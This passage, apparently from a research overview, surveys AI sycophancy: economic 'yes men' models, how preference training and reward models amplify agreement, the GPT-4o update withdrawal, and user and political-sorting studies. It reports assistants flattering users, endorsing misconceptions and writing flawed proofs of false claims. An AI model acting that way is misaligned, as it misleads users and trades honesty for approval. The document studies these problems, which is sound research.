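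### Paying a worker to agree

The same difficulty arises when a manager has to judge work she can't check. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) studies a firm that wants workers to put effort into finding things out but can judge their findings only by a manager's opinion. The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in the blog post *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants to estimate some number, and a worker who tries harder gets a more accurate estimate. The boss has her own, noisier estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, she can reward the worker only for coming close to her estimate.

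Suppose a worker researches the best price for a product, and her pay depends on how close her report is to her boss's private guess. Her research points to $100, with a typical error of $10, and the boss's guess has a typical error of $20. If she knows nothing about that guess, $100 is also her best estimate of it, so she reports $100. Better research would bring her report closer to the boss's guess on average, so her pay encourages both effort and honesty.

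Now suppose she picks up a hint that the boss has $80 in mind, and the hint has a typical error of $20. The hint is weak evidence about the right price and should move her estimate only to about $98. It is much better evidence about the boss's guess, and the report most likely to come close to that guess is about $89. If she saw the guess itself, she would report it exactly, and her research would add nothing to her pay.

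A firm can remove this temptation by not paying for agreement, but then the worker has less reason to work hard. Prendergast shows that firms may do best to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that an optimally designed contract can avoid this trade-off and secure both effort and truthful reports.

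A developer faces a similar choice about whether to train on users' ratings. Ignoring them would remove one reward for agreement but also discard useful information, since OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Hanson points out that a boss in this model should hide her opinion for as long as possible. But users often include their opinion in the question, which puts the assistant in the position of the worker who has seen the boss's guess.

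### A toy example

The rater in this illustrative example is much simpler than the Bayesian reader in the 2006 model. She judges answers to yes-or-no questions, and her own view is correct on 75% of them. She approves every answer that matches her view, rejects the rest, and learns nothing from any of them.

If a user is right 75% of the time and approves only of answers that match her view, she will approve of a perfectly accurate assistant's answers 75% of the time. She will always approve of an assistant that repeats her view, although it is right only 75% of the time. Training on her approval alone therefore favours the assistant that repeats her view.

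Suppose the developer scores a random share v of answers on verified correctness and leaves the rest to the rater. The average scores are

- perfect assistant: v + 0.75(1 − v)
- echo: 0.75v + (1 − v).

The perfect assistant scores higher than the echo when v exceeds 0.5, regardless of the rater's accuracy. On the questions she gets wrong, the perfect assistant loses her approval and the echo fails verification, and the penalty is the same size in both cases.

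An assistant that makes mistakes needs more verification. If it is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent of the rater's, it matches her view on 72.5% of questions: 71.25% where both are right and 1.25% where both are wrong. In general, an assistant with accuracy a that wins approval at rate m overtakes the echo at

v = (1 − m) / [(1 − m) + (a − 0.75)].

| Assistant's accuracy | Approval rate | Share v needed to beat the echo |
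|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 0.50 |
| 95% | 72.5% | 0.58 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.67 |
| 80% | 65% | 0.88 |

An assistant that is no more accurate than the rater never earns more approval than one that echoes her beliefs. A more accurate rater doesn't lower the threshold for v. If she is right 90% of the time, the assistant that is right 95% of the time earns more approval than the echo only when v exceeds 0.74, because the echo of an accurate rater is usually correct. For the same reason, the echo does less harm.

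The example leaves out the possibility that a well-explained answer can change a real rater's mind. It also assumes that the developer picks the verified answers at random. In practice, developers can check mathematics and computer code far more easily than political or personal advice. If half the questions are about mathematics and the developer verifies all of those and none of the others, v is 0.5 overall. But an assistant that treats the two groups of questions differently would score highest by being accurate in mathematics and repeating the user's beliefs elsewhere.

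### What raters reward

The early evidence on real raters comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The study analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, and a statistical model used the results to predict the workers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

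Sharma and colleagues then had a model write persuasive answers that endorsed 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored these answers above a bare correction 95% of the time, in large part because a bare correction offers so little. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the persuasive answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

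A further test compared selecting answers for approval with selecting them for truthfulness. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and a scorer picked the best one. When Claude 2's preference model was the scorer, about 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the scorer always ranked truthful answers first.

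A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user can be right, because the user's claim may be valid. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones in HH-RLHF and two newer datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who try out models on a public website, and Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

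| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with the user, but some of this preference came from cases where the user was right. Chatbot Arena was an exception, as its voters favoured agreement most strongly when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. The bias therefore depends a good deal on which raters a developer asks and how it asks them.

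One possible reason is that Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to prompts they wrote, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. The 2006 model has a similar mechanism. The table is consistent with the conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their users, questions and instructions.

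### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira and colleagues also show how a weak preference can become a strong habit. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and suppose for simplicity that every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer another. Ideal training then changes the odds that the model agrees as follows:

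new odds = old odds × e^β(r_agree − r_correct).

Here β measures how hard training pushes toward high scores instead of keeping the model close to its starting point.

Suppose the model initially agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. Agreement rises to 23% when β is 1, 41% when β is 5, and 65% when β is 10. If raters instead chose the correction 55% of the time, training at β = 10 would reduce agreement to 3%. Strong training turns a narrow majority among raters into a large change in behaviour in the direction the majority favours.

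In practice, scores vary among sycophantic answers and among corrections, and strong training depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers. A few very persuasive sycophantic answers can therefore make the assistant agree with users more often, even if corrections score better on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user who suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several ordinary answers, sycophancy rose with the number of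 answers on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and fell on the others.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rules that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases under the emphasising rules and 36.9% under the suppressing ones. This 3-point difference is modest, given that they had picked values likely to produce one. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

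Sycophancy also has sources other than preferences. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks three behaviours across training stages: giving up a correct answer under pressure, mirroring opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. These behaviours may have different causes.

### The GPT-4o update

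In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

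Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The toy example shows how a small change of this kind could matter. Lowering v from 0.60 to 0.55 is enough for the echo to score higher than the assistant that is right 95% of the time.

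Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. It later promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

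This is the clearest public case of user approval misleading a developer, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not separated the effects. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem.

### Is sycophancy worse where answers are hard to verify?

If developers verify more answers in mathematics than in law, and more in law than on matters of opinion, sycophancy should increase in that order. Most comparisons between subjects fit this prediction, including the one between international law and elementary mathematics in Çelebi and colleagues' benchmark. Cheng and Reshidi also cite a 2025 study by Ranaldi and Pucci that found more sycophancy on questions of opinion than on questions with an objective answer. The preference data fit too, since raters in all three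 datasets favoured agreement more on contested moral claims than on contested factual ones.

Opinion questions are an awkward test of sycophancy because they have no correct answer for the assistant to abandon, and a user's values may properly affect the advice she gets. *Pander Score* (2026) avoids these problems by considering only factual claims. It defines pandering as adjusting support for a claim to match the user's apparent stance more than any new evidence she has given justifies. By this standard, a model that gives some weight to a real expert's view may be reasoning well. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), by contrast, one user offers an answer but admits to being wrong about such things almost every time, so the model has no good reason to adopt her suggestion.

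*BrokenMath* (2025) tested whether models would accept false mathematical statements and try to prove them. They did so less often in algebra and number theory than in geometry and combinatorics. The paper attributes this to symbolic calculation, which makes claims in algebra and number theory easier to confirm or refute. In geometry, some models used algebra to show that the user's claim was false, then suggested that a geometric argument might still support it and produced a flawed proof.

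Skill is a rival explanation, since a model that knows the answer is less likely to accept a wrong one. Shapira and colleagues' analysis supports this, because if a model almost never agrees with a false claim before preference training, the training has little agreement to amplify. Skill alone doesn't easily explain the *BrokenMath* results, though, because models were much better at algebra than at any other field, yet number theory also had low sycophancy. But ease of checking in that study means how easily the model can test a claim as it answers, not how easily a developer can check answers during training.

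Knowledge seems to matter a great deal in law. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) tested a range of models on 51 questions with false premises about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of the premises, while most of the others were vulnerable to them. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 81% to 97%. The result still shows that a model can resist false claims in a specialised field where few users could check the answer.

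Differences between benchmarks can also look like differences between subjects, so a law score from one benchmark can't safely be compared with a mathematics score from another. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that SycEval, a common test in which a user pushes back against the model's answer, varies the timing and strength of the pushback together. It also cites work showing that models respond differently when a user phrases a claim as a question instead of an assertion.

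The evidence is consistent with the prediction but doesn't isolate the cause. Isolating it would require training two copies of one model on the same questions, with different shares of verified answers. Until someone runs that experiment, scrutiny avoidance and lack of knowledge both remain plausible explanations for the pattern.

Models differ at least as much as subjects do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-4o Mini to Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on nearly 3,300 prompts that invited inappropriate agreement. When the models had no information about the user beyond the prompt, the rate of such agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The lowest rate shows that a developer can nearly eliminate sycophancy on such a test, but the figures don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to provoke it. A model's default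 behaviour can also mislead people in other settings. Batista and Griffiths (2026) found in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that default GPT-5.1 hindered people in a rule-finding game about as much as a version instructed to confirm their guesses.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that all 14 models they tested became more sycophantic when a one-paragraph profile of the user appeared directly before her question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of seven percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 14% of prompts in which the user seemed very open to disagreement and 34% of those in which she did not.

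## How users rate and use assistants that agree with them

Raters who compare two written answers tend to favour the one that agrees with the user, but they may not have the same preference when they talk to an assistant themselves. It is also unclear how much an agreeable assistant misleads its users.

### Approval falls when an assistant disagrees

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm the user before raising any concern, and the strongly sycophantic one had to agree even when it would otherwise have disagreed. The default version received no extra instructions.

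The instructions made almost no difference to accuracy on neutral knowledge questions, of which all four versions of the model answered 53% or 54% correctly. The versions differed much more when a simulated user kept challenging their answers and supporting a wrong one.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policies, each person with one version of the assistant. The policies were stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated the assistant on five-point scales. The table compares the other versions' ratings with the objective version's.

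| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, relative to objective | Satisfaction, relative to objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the objective version less than the default, by 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78).

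Participants weren't judging accuracy when they gave these ratings, since they never saw the accuracy test and the policies they discussed have no correct answer. The objective version of the assistant was also instructed to skip unnecessary praise, push back directly and stop once it had made its point, so some people may have minded its brusqueness more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain note that their design can't separate the two.

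Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found a similar preference when 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. On seven-point scales, participants whose version took their side rated its quality 0.46 points higher than the other group rated theirs, and were 0.61 points more inclined to use it again.

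The comparison favored the supportive version because the other was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues 2025, a preprint of the same paper). People who prefer support to condemnation don't necessarily prefer flattery to honest advice. The experiment had no neutral version, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

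*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones at the opposite extreme, which challenged their beliefs, and chose to talk to the sycophantic ones more.

### Extra agreement earns no extra approval

Neither of Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions received significantly higher ratings than the default, and satisfaction with the strongly sycophantic version was about 0.12 points lower. But only about 50 people used each version, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

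A much larger experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* points the same way. The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann collected ratings of about 10,000 conversations with either a default assistant, designed to resemble ChatGPT, or one told to help users feel confident in whichever option they were leaning towards. Participants found the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again (95% confidence interval −3.1 to 0.1). To encourage honest answers, Conlon and Schwardmann acted on this last choice for 1% of participants.

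These differences are tiny compared with the effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o, which raised usefulness by 0.18 points and demand by more than five percentage points. The results therefore don't show that people much dislike extra sycophancy, but they suggest that any general demand for it is small.

One likely reason is that default assistants already often agree with users. On a set of questions about language research, Naveed and Fain's default assistant gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 71.7% of the time, where an impartial assistant would average 50%. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions, on average, 49% more often than people did.

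Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, every model offered more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has not risen since 2024, and the researchers suggest that companies may already be giving users about as much agreement as they want. Similar training methods could also produce the same pattern without anyone aiming for it.

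As with the news ratings on Gallup and Knight's website, disagreement lowered approval more than extra agreement raised it. The same caution applies, because satisfaction with Naveed and Fain's default version already averaged 4.41 out of five, which left little room for an increase.

Users may also enjoy extra agreement but still want the information it displaces. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic assistant mentioned fewer facts than the default and gave the right answer less often on tasks that had one. This loss of information may have offset the appeal of its warmth.

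### How a sycophantic assistant can narrow disagreement

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly wanted to know what people decided. Each of their 1,510 American participants completed ten of 30 tasks, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning and then decided, either alone or after talking to one of the two assistants for up to four minutes.

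Both assistants were sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations that the default raised favoured the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the other version.

Without an assistant, people with opposite leanings made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the default assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic version narrowed it by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On tasks with a correct answer, the default assistant also reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

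Most experts expected a different result. When Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with their model of users who expect sycophancy and correct for it. Two users have different best guesses, g₁ and g₂, with g₁ the higher. The assistant has evidence s about the best choice. It balances pleasing each user against reporting its evidence accurately, so it shifts its message by an amount b toward her leaning. The user with the higher guess hears s + b, and the other hears s − b.

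Neither user knows b exactly, but both know its average, b̄. Each removes the expected shift from the message and combines what is left with her own guess:

choice = (1 − w) × own guess + w × corrected message.

The weight w is larger when she is unsure of her own guess. It is smaller when the assistant's evidence is noisy or its sycophancy is hard to predict. The gap between the two users' choices changes by

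w[2(b − b̄) − (g₁ − g₂)].

Suppose one user is inclined to invest $70 of her $100 and another $30. The assistant's evidence points to $60, both users expect a shift of $10, and w is 0.2.

| Actual shift | Messages | Corrected messages | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $70 and $50 | $60 and $60 | $68 and $36 | $32 |
| $20 | $80 and $40 | $70 and $50 | $70 and $34 | $36 |
| $30 | $90 and $30 | $80 and $40 | $72 and $32 | $40 |
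| $40 | $100 and $20 | $90 and $30 | $74 and $30 | $44 |

An assistant that is exactly as sycophantic as users expect reduces the gap from $40 to $32. A shift of $25 would have the same effect if users expected it, because they would still work out the $60. Only the unexpected part of the shift distorts their choices, and the assistant still narrows the gap as long as that part is less than half the original gap.

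The experimental results fit this account if participants expected about as much sycophancy as the default showed. The default's effect then implies a w of about 0.21. The other version would have to shift its advice about 0.44 standard deviations further than participants expected to have almost no effect on the gap.

The model predicts less convergence among users who underestimate sycophancy, and Conlon and Schwardmann found less convergence among people who use AI less than weekly. But those people also rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations less useful. They may have given the assistant's advice less weight, which would reduce convergence even if they understood its sycophancy perfectly.

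A constant shift is also an unusually easy bias to correct, because a user can subtract $10 from a recommendation. She can't recover a fact that the assistant left out. The more sycophantic version gave fewer facts, so it may have failed to bring people's views closer together because it left out information rather than because its slant surprised them.

### Growing surer without learning more

Batista and Griffiths model a user who doesn't know the assistant is biased. She tells it her hypothesis, and it replies with examples that would be typical if she were right. She treats them as a fair sample of the world.

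Suppose many users each give rule A a 60% chance of being true and rule B a 40% chance. Under rule A, 80% of examples are even numbers, and under rule B only 20% are. A user who asks about rule A will mostly see even numbers. The first even number raises her belief in A from 60% to 86%, and a second raises it to 96%.

If 60% of users ask about rule A and 40% ask about rule B, most of each group will become almost certain of the rule they asked about. In the long run, about 60% of all users will believe A and 40% will believe B, whichever rule is true. The average belief in A stays at 60%, as if nobody had consulted the assistant, but everyone is more confident. A fair sample of examples would have led nearly all users to the true rule.

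Batista and Griffiths tested this by showing 557 people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asking them to find the rule behind the sequence. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many narrower rules also fit, such as "increases by two". Participants guessed, saw a new sequence from GPT-5.1 and guessed again, for three rounds.

| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
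|---|---|
| From a random list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| As it liked, while praising the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| As it liked, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

The default assistant also raised people's confidence about as much as the one that chose sequences to fit their guesses. The evidence on confidence is weaker than that on discovery, because 16% of the group that saw random sequences never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses.

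Every sequence in the random and confirming groups obeyed the true rule, so an assistant can mislead people without saying anything false. The comparison with contradiction is less clear, because sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses did not help them significantly more than sequences chosen to fit those guesses.

A user's beliefs can also grow more extreme from one conversation to the next. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a model in which an assistant affirms a user's hunch, then affirms the bolder version she returns with. Even a user who updates her beliefs perfectly can spiral into delusion in this model, so good reasoning alone doesn't protect her. Users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model are safe because they reason well and also know roughly how far the assistant slants.

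Experiments on politics and personal conflict also found evidence of harm. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people whose assistant took their side felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour.

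The participants may well have been right in some of those quarrels. Cheng and colleagues' written scenarios are better evidence that agreement misleads people, because they came from online posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants imagined themselves as the writer, and in one study those who read a supportive reply rated themselves about two points more in the right than those who read a critical one.

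### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare a sycophantic assistant with different alternatives. Conlon and Schwardmann compare it with no assistant, while Batista and Griffiths compare it with a fair source of examples. Both results can be true, because a biased adviser can leave someone better informed than she would be alone but worse informed than she would be with an impartial one.

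Cheng and colleagues compared an assistant that supports the user with one that condemns her. They had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much the supportive assistant raised people's sense of being right and how much the critical one lowered it. The supportive assistant represents ordinary use fairly well, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

Rathje and colleagues did test an ordinary assistant. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that 1,083 people talked to GPT-4o in the first experiment. Some discussed gun control with a version that had no special instructions, and a control group talked about cats and dogs. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, the standard models in this research had no effect on attitudes. The shifts in attitudes came from chatbots that the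 researchers had told to agree or disagree.

The task matters too. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, the assistant could do some arithmetic or mention something participants had overlooked, and participants could judge the argument for themselves. In the guessing game, players can't tell from a sequence why the assistant chose it, so they have nothing to correct for. When a user asks about a quarrel, the assistant gets only the user's side, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.

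Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence on their moral tasks as on the others, so moral questions alone don't explain the difference. But sharing $3 with a stranger threatens a person's self-image less than admitting fault to a friend does, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity is at stake.

The studies also measure different outcomes. Two people's choices can move closer together without either choice getting better, and many of the 30 tasks have no correct answer. Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean better choices either. Confidence rose in both the guessing game and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but participants in the latter also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

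Approval can change while the quality of people's work stays the same. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails and revise them with feedback from one of the four versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with seven for those who used the mildly sycophantic version. But the final quality of the emails, as graded by a language model, did not differ significantly. The emails were fairly easy to write, so better feedback may have had little room to improve them.

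All these conversations were short. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week study of personal advice. Sycophantic assistants provided emotional support immediately, but they also changed how people approached their closest relationships. A rating taken after one conversation would reflect the support but miss the later change.

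The studies agree more closely that one-sided information changes people's minds more than flattery or validation does. In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that presented facts with ones that only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts made attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting in which slanted information affected attitudes strongly and a sycophantic tone affected them less. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the balance of arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did.

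If people like these assistants mostly for the validation and are misled mostly by the selection of facts, developers could have an assistant give both sides of an argument in a friendly way without losing much approval. Naveed and Fain's objective version doesn't test this, because it was less warm as well as less agreeable.

### Do users infer accuracy or enjoy agreement?

None of these studies shows whether users favor assistants that agree with them because they infer that those assistants are accurate or because they like agreement. Newspaper sales are hard to interpret for the same reason. Rathje and colleagues come closest, but their third experiment separates what people enjoy from what changes their attitudes, and neither of these shows why people think a source is accurate.

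The participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed with them as highly biased. People who judge accuracy by agreement would respond this way, but so would people who marked a chatbot down because they were annoyed at being contradicted.

Questions about trust have the same weakness. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, taking the user's side raised trust in the assistant's ability by 0.43 points and trust in its morals by 0.45. Participants might have judged its competence and character separately, but a general good feeling about the assistant would also raise both ratings by similar amounts.

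Some evidence suggests that people want information from assistants. Before each decision, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they wanted to use a chatbot on that task or save the chatbot for a later one. Participants chose to use it more often on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less often on moral ones. People looking mainly for validation would probably have done the reverse. Still, a person can consult an assistant for its knowledge and then rate it by how pleasant it was.

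A better test would use questions with known answers and two equally warm assistants, one of which agreed with the user more often. Researchers could pay users to estimate each assistant's accuracy, then show them the true figures and let them choose one. As with news readers, any preference for the more agreeable assistant that remained should come from a liking for agreement itself.

For now, the evidence supports only a limited version of the claim that users reward slant. A developer could expect better ratings from making a blunt assistant as agreeable as today's default assistants, but probably not from making it more agreeable than that. Either motive could produce this pattern, so it is unclear whether publishing an assistant's accuracy would remove the ratings advantage.

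Ratings matter to a company mainly if they affect which assistant people use. Cheng and colleagues measured only participants' stated intention to return, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants chose between chatbots for a single later conversation. Neither result shows how many people would leave an assistant because it contradicted them, or choose a rival because it seemed to share their politics.

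## Political sorting of users among AI assistants

AI assistants could divide their users by politics, as newspapers do in a segmented market, even if no company decides to slant its assistant's answers. Suppose slightly more Republicans than Democrats use one assistant, and its developer trains it on its own users' ratings. Its answers will drift to the right, which attracts more Republicans and puts off some Democrats, so the next round of ratings is more one-sided. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues call this loop the centrifugal alignment spiral in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026).

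The loop works only if people choose assistants partly by politics, one-sided ratings change how a model answers, and users notice and respond to the change. The evidence for the first condition comes from people and for the second from models. Nobody has tested the third directly, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated it.

### Do people choose assistants by politics?

Heseltine, Bail and colleagues had already studied the first link in *Political identity drives choice of large language models* (2026), which Törnberg and colleagues summarise. In that experiment, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and chose which system to use. Some saw brand names and others saw neutral labels. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The parties' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points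 in the first task and 19.9 points in a later one that paid for accurate answers.

If participants had merely enjoyed agreement, they should have cared less about politics once they were paid for accuracy. The result fits better with the explanation that they took political agreement as a sign of accuracy, whether by sound inference or wishful thinking. It doesn't show that the payment made politics matter more, because participants also had more experience with the systems by the later task.

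About 71% of participants went back to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random among the four. The rate was about 77% with brand names and 65% with neutral labels, so most of this loyalty didn't depend on the brand.

People's politics affects their choice of AI system more when the system's leaning is obvious. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), people chose between a fact-checking bot designed to lean left and one designed to lean right. The left-leaning bot was chosen by 88.8% of liberals, 75.4% of moderates and about 36% of conservatives.

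There are also signs of sorting outside the laboratory. *@Grok Is This True?* found that on the social network X, people who ask Grok to check a post lean Republican, while those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic. A partisan reputation may also limit what the other side learns from an assistant. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive.

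However, a company's political image can differ from the leaning of its model's answers. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher two years later. Yet Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that when researchers told OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races, it picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, while Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%. OpenAI replied that the test used its developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. If Republicans did move to a left-leaning assistant because they liked the company, their ratings would reverse the loop by pulling the assistant back toward the middle.

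### What one-sided ratings do to a model

To test the second link, Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on ratings from simulated users, 90% of them Democrats for one copy and 90% Republicans for the other. The simulated users' preferences came from Pew opinion surveys. For each of 500 survey questions, the model wrote eight answers, each choosing one of the listed options. Simulated users preferred answers whose option was popular among real members of their party and rejected answers whose option was unpopular with them.

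The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely, without describing the user.

| Model | Questions answered differently, strong training | Questions answered differently, gentler training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | – |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 3.8% |

The strong-training figures are averages over five runs. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. But the political shift was smaller than these percentages suggest. If we score each answer by its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans, the two copies' average scores differed by only about 2.4 to 4.5 percentage points, so many of the changed answers must have had little political direction or cancelled each other out.

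For Qwen, the effect spread to subjects left out of its training. When Törnberg and colleagues removed a whole area, such as economic policy, from the training questions, the two copies still disagreed on 34% to 40% of questions in that area. The effect spread less consistently in the other two models.

The test is deliberately extreme. If two assistants shared the market and the parties' choices differed by 20 points, each audience would be split about 60/40, not 90/10. The simulated Democrats also all had the same preferences, unlike real Democrats. The experiment shows that one-sided ratings can make small models diverge, but not that this has happened to any commercial assistant.

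Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. Users' ratings may have contributed to this change, but Grok's developer could also have changed the model's politics directly.

### Mixing the audiences' ratings

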